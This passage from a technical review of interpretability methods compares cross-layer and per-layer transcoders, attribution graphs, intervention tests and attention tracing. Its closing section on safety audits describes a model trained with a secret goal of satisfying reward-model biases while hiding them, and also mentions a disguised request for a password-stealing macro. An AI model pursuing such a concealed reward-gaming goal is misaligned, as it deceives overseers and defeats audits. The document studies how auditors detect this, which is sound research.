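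A graph drawn from this CLT has arrows to $i$ from the inputs but none from $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. Although the CLT reproduces every intermediate value correctly, the two layers wrongly appear to work in parallel. In the real model, the inputs affect $i$ only through the first layer's neurons.

One reader objected that a single layer could compute the whole function, so a one-layer account might be good enough. Lange replied that this model uses two steps, and that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, not only to reproduce its outputs.

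Another reader thought the example would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong answers on inputs outside the 16. The hand-built features can show what such a test might find. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the real model has $e=2$, so $i=1$. The matching one-step features for the four true cases all return 0, so they predict $i=0$.

Lange liked the suggestion but thinks faithfulness requires more than correct answers on new inputs. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An account of the first model would predict the second's answers perfectly but be wrong about how the second computes them.

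### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used depends on a feature's activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of $N$ layers, the joint length is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt N.$$

If the same $N$ layers have separate features, each with the same activation and a decoder vector of length 1, the lengths of the decoder vectors add up to $N$. The comparison is 2 against 4 with four layers, and 4 against 16 with 16 layers.

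The tanh function in the penalty makes the difference larger for strong activations. Suppose a feature with one decoder vector has a value of 2 inside the tanh, which gives a penalty of 0.96. Giving it four such vectors doubles the value to 4 but raises the penalty only to 0.999, whereas four separate features would have a total penalty of 3.86. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating a new feature at a later layer adds nearly 1.

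Some training methods remove even this small penalty for writing to more layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a penalty that counts active features, regardless of how many layers they write to.

A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. The hand-built shortcut, for example, needs four features to replace one second-layer neuron. The extra features don't by themselves increase the penalty, because only one of the four is active at a time and the penalty depends on the active features, not on the size of the dictionary.

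Dictionary size eventually limits a CLT's ability to skip steps. With $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, $2^n$ combinations make every XOR true. A table for 15 pairs would need 32,768 features, as many as some published CLTs have in a whole layer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be impossible in larger models, which would force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps. But real text contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and training rewards a CLT only for the ones that occur. The incentive to skip steps should therefore be strongest for text that repeats often.

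### Early layers do more of the work

If CLTs move later computation into early features, those features should be more numerous and more influential than in PLTs. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active at each. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer. The researchers trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training alone can't explain the difference.

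Attribution graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 show the same tendency. For each prompt, the researchers added up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction, starting from layer 0. With PLTs, the total grew roughly linearly across the layers. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet. There were 60 prompts according to the method description, but 45 according to the plot's caption.

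These results fit the theory, but they would also occur if CLTs worked as intended. A concept that appears at layer 0 and persists needs only one CLT feature, at layer 0. This raises L0 (the number of active features) in early layers relative to later ones, and it attributes everything the feature writes, even at layer 20, to layer 0. The Gemma comparison has another weakness because the CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups with different training methods.

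The strength of the concentration also depends on the CLT. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B had the largest number of active features, though the earliest layers still had more than one would expect from how hard they are to reconstruct.

A CLT that uses late features can still depart from the model's known mechanism. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features for GPT-2 and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that particular neurons in GPT-2 compare the years, promoting those after the starting year and suppressing those before it.

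The CLT features with the most influence on the answer were often in later layers. The one that contributed most to "18" was at layer 8 (of layers 0 to 11). It responds to later years in passages full of dates, which suits the task. But while the neurons compare years, this feature's effect on the output hardly depends on the starting year, and it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790.

The mismatch may be only weak evidence about whether the transcoder skips steps. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, so it would naturally find ones that promote numbers above about 11. The researchers also note that they measured each feature's effect separately, while the comparison might depend on several features together.

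### Two explanations of the same licence

The most detailed comparison in a real language model uses the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 correctly predicts "sell", the next word in the licence. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model recites the text from memory or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

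In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they bring the probability of "sell" close to 100%. The verb-list features receive input from the verbs in the prompt and from features for legal and software text. Words specific to the licence also link directly to the "sell" features, and memory may contribute through these links. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar throughout, and memory adds a correction.

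The CLT graph has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1, which either identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word.

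To test whether the verb-list features are specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without such lists. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. So they are not specific to the licence, but the 9 verb-list prompts where they were not active as expected suggest that their description is too broad.

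The researchers then steered two of these features, at layers 22 and 25, with a strength of −0.7, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change shifted the predictions on an invented licence with a similar list of verbs from present-tense verbs towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

Both tests are evidence against treating the verb-list features as part of the model's memory of the licence, since the features are active and have an effect outside it. The steering result is weaker evidence, because reversing a late feature that promotes present-tense verbs will almost inevitably suppress them, whether or not the model normally relies on that feature. Setting the features to zero and measuring how far the probability of "sell" falls would be a better test of what they contribute.

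The case also doesn't establish why the CLT lacks these features. The reader who had defended a one-layer account of the toy model suggested that this CLT may have missed a feature in this instance. Lange answered that missing such features is the problem the post describes, and that the loss encourages it. One example can't show whether the cause is a systematic bias or an ordinary gap. Telling them apart would require training matched CLTs and PLTs and counting how many features with tested effects each type misses at each depth.

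It is also uncertain whether the PLT graph is correct. Lange and colleagues allow that Gemma 2 may look up the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLT graph would show a step that the model doesn't take. Lange also mentions that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which ought to be their simplest case. The lookup account doesn't easily explain this result.

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

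When two layers work in parallel, a PLT can show a step that the model doesn't take. In the earlier example, layer 5 writes 0.6 units of French legal text and layer 6 adds 0.4 without using layer 5's result. A PLT for layer 6 could produce the correct 0.4 by multiplying layer 5's 0.6 by two thirds. It would make no error on any ordinary text, but its graph would wrongly show layer 6 using layer 5's result.

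A transcoder for a single layer can also learn its own shortcut. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that replaces each of its inputs by its absolute value:

$$y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

The inputs don't interact, and a transcoder trained on random data learns features that are almost exactly these. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for it, of the form

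$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The original network does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not. It does so because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. Such features appear only when the data contain repetition and training penalises non-sparse activity, and how strongly they form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

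With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the feature returns 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and correctly sets the first three outputs to 1. If the first input falls to 0.9, the network's first output falls to 0.9 and the others stay at 1, but the feature returns 0.9 and lowers all three. In a graph, each output would appear to depend on all three inputs.

The MIT licence is a plausible place for this kind of error because software collections contain so many copies of it. The CLT feature for the commas in the licence's verb list looks much like a memorised data point. If so, the sparsity penalty and the repetition could have produced it even without cross-layer decoders.

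Addition is another example. *The Circuits Research Landscape* cites evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show "lookup table" features, each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs. Training a transcoder preserves information about the numbers but doesn't reward preserving their geometry, so the transcoder replaces the general method with many special cases.

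Low error does little to rule out these problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests dictionaries on a model whose true features are known. A PLT rebuilt the MLP output with only 1% error, but the directions its features write had an average cosine of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an average cosine of 0.465.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar discrepancies in real models by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much a small change in each input changes each output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all of this agreement came from features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only 0.05.

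Features that resemble neurons are also the most likely to reappear when training starts from another seed. In a pair of transcoders with 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those resembled a neuron. The remaining features can still be readable. For example, transcoders had features for two-word phrases that almost no single neuron detects, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these as separate features.

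They did a preliminary check on two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For each feature, they measured what share of its squared decoder length lies in later layers, and how closely its encoder matches a neuron in the layer it reads. The two measures were negatively correlated in every layer they tested, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that resemble no neuron typically had more than 80% of their decoder in later layers.

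Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But it is also consistent with the original case for CLTs. A feature that neurons in five layers build together should write to all five, and it need not resemble any one neuron in the first. Slopes are an imperfect standard too. Olah expects superposition to blur a real MLP's Jacobian, because each active feature uses neurons that also serve other features, so even an ideal transcoder should not match it perfectly.

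### Breaking the handoff

Since either kind of transcoder may be wrong, Lange and colleagues propose testing the model itself by removing what one layer passes to the next and checking whether the second layer still makes its contribution. The same edit is used to distinguish joint construction from amplification.

In the Boolean model with input (1, −1, −1, 1), subtracting $e$ and $h$ from what the second layer reads makes the neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$, which changes the answer from true to false. The CLT still writes $i=1$ because it never read $e$ or $h$. In the French example, removing layer 5's contribution does not affect the real layer 6, which still writes 0.4. This time the PLT is wrong, because it predicts that layer 6 will write nothing.

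To tell the two cases apart, the edit has to cut the connection between the layers and leave both layers running. Deleting a neuron doesn't work because it removes output in both cases. Without the second-layer neuron, nothing writes $i$, but deleting a neuron that works in parallel also removes whatever it writes.

Lange and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that requires no intervention. They regard it as clear evidence of two steps when one layer writes along a direction nearly perpendicular to the next layer's. That seems too strong, because layers often write the same concept along a new direction, and two layers can detect a concept independently and write it along perpendicular directions. Perpendicular writing is a reason to run the handoff test, but it can't replace the test.

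The test is easy in the toy model because every value has its own direction and the researchers know which ones to remove. In a language model, researchers must first identify the intermediate feature, and a CLT that skipped it can't help them find it. They can look for candidates in a PLT graph or among the neurons. Lange and colleagues recommend being suspicious of a CLT when it has no active features at a layer whose neurons are clearly active, or when its L0 is much more concentrated in early layers than the L0 of PLTs for the same model.

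### Changing how CLTs are trained

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. A feature that writes to $N$ layers would then receive about the same penalty as $N$ features, instead of a smaller one. They had not trained a CLT this way, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how L0 varied between layers. The reader also reported that the decoder lengths became more uneven, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

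The tanh may explain why so little changed, because the reader added up the separate lengths inside it. In the earlier example of a feature with four decoder vectors, this raises the tanh's input from 4 to 8, but the penalty only from 0.999 to almost exactly 1. To reach 3.86, the penalty would have to apply a separate tanh to each layer and then add the results. The reader's version should make more difference for weak activations, where tanh is nearly linear. The experiment is therefore not a full test of the idea, and it measured only L0, not whether the CLT recovered missing steps.

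Another option is to let each feature write only to a few layers after the one it reads. For an 80-layer model, each feature added to every layer would require about 400 decoder vectors with a five-layer window, compared with 3,240 in a full CLT. The window would block the longest jumps, such as those from layer 0 to the last layers. Shortcuts within the window would remain possible, and a two-layer window already covers the whole Boolean model. The window would also split any concept that persists beyond it into several features, which CLTs are partly meant to avoid.

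Penalising uneven L0 directly has the opposite risk. Some layers may do little that is new, and a CLT that had to use the same number of features in every layer would include features in the layers that do little that don't correspond to steps the model takes.

The way training starts could also affect whether a CLT skips steps. McDougall and colleagues initialize their CLTs with features from single-layer dictionaries. They go through the dictionaries from the earliest layer onwards, and whenever they choose a feature, they exclude the later features whose encoder directions are most similar to its decoder direction, to avoid duplicates. But a later feature that reads strongly from an earlier one may be the next step of a computation rather than a copy, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. Further training can bring an excluded feature back, but with the sparsity penalty, doing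 so would do little to reduce the training loss.

Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since tried related methods on single-layer transcoders. When they started each encoder at a neuron's direction, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. They then added a loss term that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. This brought the transcoder's Jacobian closer to the MLP's than ordinary training did, but raised unexplained variance by about 1.8 percentage points.

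Olah's remedy is to penalise differences between the two Jacobians during training. Comparing the full tables would be very expensive, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{TC}}\,v\rVert^2$$

In the absolute-value example, the penalty eliminated the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly rotated. A transcoder could keep the penalty low without following the model's steps by adding features that have large weights but are barely active. These features would supply the right slopes while contributing almost nothing to the output.

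The same comparison would show the shortcut in the Boolean model. On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), a small increase in $e$ raises the second layer's output by the same amount, so the slope is 1. The CLT has no second-layer features to respond to the change, so its slope is 0, even though its reconstruction is perfect.

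## How well do attribution graphs predict the behaviour of the real model?

Comparing slopes shows how a transcoder and an MLP respond to very small changes in their input. Researchers usually test attribution graphs with larger changes. They remove or add a feature in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

### Three perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a feature's influence score predicts its importance. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted this change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. The indirect paths in a graph therefore contain information about the model.

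They then tested pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They removed one feature, measured the relative change in the activation of each later feature in the graph, and compared it with the removed feature's influence on that later feature. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. It equals 1 when influence and relative change rank the pairs in the same order. For example, if three pairs have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and removal changes the later features by 90%, 20% and 15%, the correlation is 1 although the sizes don't match. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which links matter most, but the test gives little information about how strong each link is.

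Both quantities also ignore signs, so the test can't detect when the graph shows a link as activating but the link actually suppresses. As in the acronym experiment, freezing attention nearly guarantees that direct effects match the graph, so the test is informative only for effects that pass through other features.

The third test is the most demanding because it compares the whole local replacement model with the real one. The researchers made the same change to both at one token, then measured how far each model's activations moved from their original values at every later layer. For changes to earlier features, which they consider the most natural kind, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the two movements are equally long, a cosine of 0.8 is enough to produce that error:

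$$1+1-2(0.8)=0.4$$

So after one layer, the replacement model could get the size of the effect right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees. A model that predicted no effect would have an error of 1.

The discrepancies grow over further layers. The predicted direction gets gradually less accurate, but the predicted size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen layer normalisation is a cause. If an edit doubles the length of the residual stream, the real model divides by a number twice as large, while the replacement model still divides by the old one. Errors also accumulate in per-layer transcoders.

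These results are less encouraging than the published case studies, which mostly test whether changing a whole group of features moves the output in the expected direction. One of them examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to the one 9 + 9 would give. If the same pattern held, reversing "ends in 9" would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value.

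### Where to change a feature that writes to many layers

To change a per-layer feature, a researcher edits the output of one MLP. A cross-layer feature writes to the outputs of many MLPs, and editing all of them can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit at layer 1 and 0.5 at layer 2. In the real model, layer 2 may compute its 0.5 from layer 1's output. If so, adding 1 unit at layer 1 already makes layer 2 add 0.5, and adding the feature's 0.5 at layer 2 as well brings the total to 2 instead of 1.5.

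Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the edited MLP outputs in advance from the original run and hold those MLPs at the calculated values, so the total in the example is 1.5. But an MLP held fixed can't respond to the edit, so if the edit covers every layer up to the last, the experiment tests almost nothing about later steps. The researchers therefore have to choose a layer at which the edit stops.

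This choice matters in the acronym graph, where the features for "Analytics" act on the answer "DAG" mainly through "say \_A" and other groups of features at layer 13 and beyond. Those groups can respond to an edit that stops before layer 13, but an edit that continues past them holds them at their original values. As the edit covers more layers, its effect on the answer should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

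This is a useful prediction, but the case studies weaken the test of it by trying many stopping layers and reporting the one with the largest effect. Suppose each of ten stopping layers had an independent 5% chance of a misleadingly large effect. The chance that at least one would have such an effect is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but the best of several attempts is still weaker evidence than a single planned one. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another would avoid this problem, as would trying the same number of layers with unrelated features for comparison.

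The researchers can also adjust the strength of the edit. They reversed features in the acronym experiment because setting them to zero often changes the output too little to notice. They suspect this happens because each feature captures only part of the mechanism. That is plausible, but reversing a feature also puts the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used stronger controls and let attention respond to the interventions. They used Gemma 2, a public CLT and prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their method automatically groups a graph's features by how they respond to a few related prompts. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the groups for the first city, state and capital and amplified those for the second.

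This redirected the answer in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Swapping random features from the same layers worked in 0.7%, and swapping the features with the most influence in the graph worked in only 4.2%. The influential features probably did poorly because many of them, such as those for "capital", are needed for every state, so swapping them changes nothing. Influence measures how much a feature contributes to an answer, not whether it determines *which* answer the model gives.

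The 72.8% success rate is a best case, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked, starting at 20 times the normal activation. The random and high-influence features also got a search over strengths, so that search can't explain the whole gap. Success varied widely between subjects, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters. The experiment is better evidence for the labels on the groups than for the arrows between them.

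*DifFRACT* tests per-layer graphs in an image generator. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. For ten experiments, people labelled the images without knowing which came from an edited model. Editing features chosen from the graph corrected the model's bias towards an object's usual colour more often than editing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than editing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The effects had to pass through dozens of later blocks that the graphs don't cover, so this is reasonable evidence that the graphs can guide changes to the real model.

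### Why the model looked where it did

With attention frozen, a graph can't show why a head attended to a particular token, even when that is the important question. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links "Sally" earlier in the prompt directly to the answer "Sally", which doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another.

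The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, the model answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from features connected with the letter B, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Before normalisation across tokens, a head's attention score depends on the stream at the token doing the looking, $x_q$, and at the token it looks at, $x_k$. Dividing both streams into features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

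$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two tokens, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The approximation leaves out bias terms and reconstruction errors. If a feature has activation 2 at the first token, another has activation 3 at the second, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

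For "Aunt Sally", the pairs show two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that precede names. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in those heads' attention calculations. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead.

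In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, which here are the tokens for 1945. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by weakening it on those tokens and adding it to the wrong options. But they couldn't find out how the model computes the feature, because error nodes block the path back to the question.

In some cases the choice of attention head is almost the entire computation. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but the differences between those inputs don't explain why the answer changes. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it doesn't, which a graph that adds up the contributions of all heads can't show. Replacing a "yellow" feature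 with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

The extension has drawbacks. An edge between transcoder features several layers apart combines every route through the attention heads in between. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, five layers allow $13^5=371{,}293$ routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and linking only neighbouring layers. They therefore lose the linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide, so the links may again apply only to the prompt being studied. The method also explains each token's attention score separately, although the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores too.

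Another option is to replace attention as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention layers that divides the work of the heads into smaller, more readable units. The graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, made for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, combine these units with transcoders and list the feature pairs that contribute to each attention link.

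The model itself can also be simplified. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its attention became sparse. Across ten graphs, covering 90% of the attention-related contributions took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained GPT-2, which may not solve a task the same way as the original.

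### Error nodes on unusual prompts

Even a graph that accounts for attention can end at an error node. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing macro, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what the model recognised in them.

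This failure is predictable, because training on ordinary text put little pressure on the transcoders to represent such strings. A high average completeness score on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence about the graph for an unusual one. The score has to be computed on the graph in question, preferably on the part of it that matters.

Error nodes show how much of the model's computation the features fail to capture, but nothing in the graph shows when a feature has been described wrongly. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5 when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were able to correct this because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but most concepts in ordinary language can't be checked so completely.

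### Features that were switched off

The graphs normally include only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of the reason the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan at all, but the standard graph doesn't show it because the "can't answer" features are inactive.

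Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works if a researcher already knows which prompts to compare. They suggest making the search more automatic by removing active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on. That could miss features with more than one suppressor. Suppose a "can't answer" feature would have a value of 3 without suppression, and two other features each subtract 4. Removing either one only raises the value to −1, so the feature stays off.

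### From a helix to a lookup table

A graph may also list the right features but lose the relationship between them. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, contrast adding numbers on a helix with looking sums up in a table. Seen from one end, a helix is a circle. If one turn of the circle represents ten, adding angles gives the last digit of the sum for any pair of digits. A number ending in 6 sits at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5.

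The graph for 36 + 59 contains no such rule. It has a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, and other sums need other features.

But some lookup features may be real steps. A transcoder feature adds a contribution from each number and then applies a threshold. If $f(x,y)$ is its value before the threshold, then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a simple neuron in the model has the same limitation, so the model may need intermediate steps of this kind too.

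The helix and the lookup table may thus describe the same computation at different levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP whose responses to numbers are periodic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The dictionary therefore contains important pieces of the periodic method. A graph for one sum doesn't show how these pieces work together for all sums. Researchers would have to compare many prompts to establish that.

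### Problems that both kinds of graph share

Using per-layer instead of cross-layer transcoders solves none of these four problems. Both kinds of graph normally freeze attention and list only active features. Both kinds of transcoder are trained to reconstruct MLP outputs sparsely, and this training doesn't reward preserving geometry. Both kinds of graph also have error nodes, which do more damage in per-layer graphs because the paths are longer. Only cross-layer transcoders make it hard to choose where to edit a feature, and they are also more likely to skip intermediate steps.

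### Are transcoder features just neurons?

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. Neurons in the models they studied can have positive or negative outputs, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

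These copies are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they make up 5.9% of the transcoder's features and 57.9% of its activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where the share was about 38%. They are much less common in early layers.

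These copies supply nearly all of the transcoder's first-order agreement with the MLP, measured as a cosine of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians. Each active feature adds a piece to the transcoder's Jacobian that maps a change along the feature's encoder direction to a change along its decoder direction. The pieces from features that aren't copies hardly resemble anything in the MLP. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matches or beats the full transcoder on this measure.

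This weakens the case for training transcoders to study late layers. Although they reconstruct the MLP's output better there, they don't describe its response to small changes any better, and neurons have the advantage of being part of the model. But Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two approaches only under small changes. A feature could have the wrong slope on one input and still predict what happens when a concept is removed entirely.

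Transcoders still do better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the feature or neuron that best detected each one, then checked the text that activated it most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. On a broader set of classification tasks, however, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested.

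Neurons' strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones more often mix unrelated things. When Gemma 3 translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active, and each responds to several concepts. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time and has features specifically for red. These features are easier to understand, though the model may not use them as units.

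Neurons are therefore a sensible starting point in late layers, and a transcoder is worth training when the question concerns a concept that no single neuron represents. The comparison gives less reason to abandon transcoders in early layers, where few features match neurons. A path needs less support from interventions when its features resemble neurons, because the model's own weights already provide some support for it.

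## What can a safety audit conclude from a traced circuit?

Suppose an auditor finds a path in an attribution graph from a feature for "this is a test" to a well-behaved answer. The auditor might want to make any of three claims:

- **Presence:** the model represents the concept on this input.
- **Cause:** the model would have answered differently without it.
- **Exclusivity:** no other path leads to the same behaviour.

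A dictionary for a single layer can be enough to show that a concept is present. Showing that the concept causes a behaviour requires editing the original model, because an attribution graph describes a replacement model. Showing that nothing else causes the behaviour is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out paths they didn't find. A graph covers one prompt, usually leaves out inactive features, and can't show what its error nodes contain. Safety decisions often depend on ruling out other paths, because if a developer disables one path to a dangerous behaviour and releases the model, a second path could still produce the behaviour.

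### A model with a hidden goal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in a model that Marks and co-workers had trained to have a secret goal. Its training text included a fictional study about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then acted more often on other biases in the study that it had never been trained to satisfy. This suggests that it had learned a general goal of satisfying reward models' biases, not just separate habits.

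The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features for this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost only in text about the fictional study or its biases, yet it was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they gave the model only the questions, without the conversation format, it was active in one of the 100, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the bare questions.

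This is good evidence of presence, but a feature that is active in every conversation can't show which answers the goal affected. To test that, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features and sampled new answers:

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
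| Advising the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The drops are evidence that the circuit helps cause the behaviour on these prompts. They don't show that it is the only cause, because the remaining 12% in the first row could come from another path, from bias features that the dictionary lacks, or from incomplete suppression. The 0% doesn't rule out the behaviour either, because it comes from 50 samples, and a behaviour with a true rate of 5.8% would be absent from 50 samples about one time in 20.

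The chocolate bias shows why an audit needs separate tests for whether features cause a behavior and whether they are its only cause. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answers "Chocolate". In the graph, the path through the bias features is weak, while several stronger paths run directly from general recipe features to "chocolate". Training seems to have taught the model to give this answer even without the hidden goal. But steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

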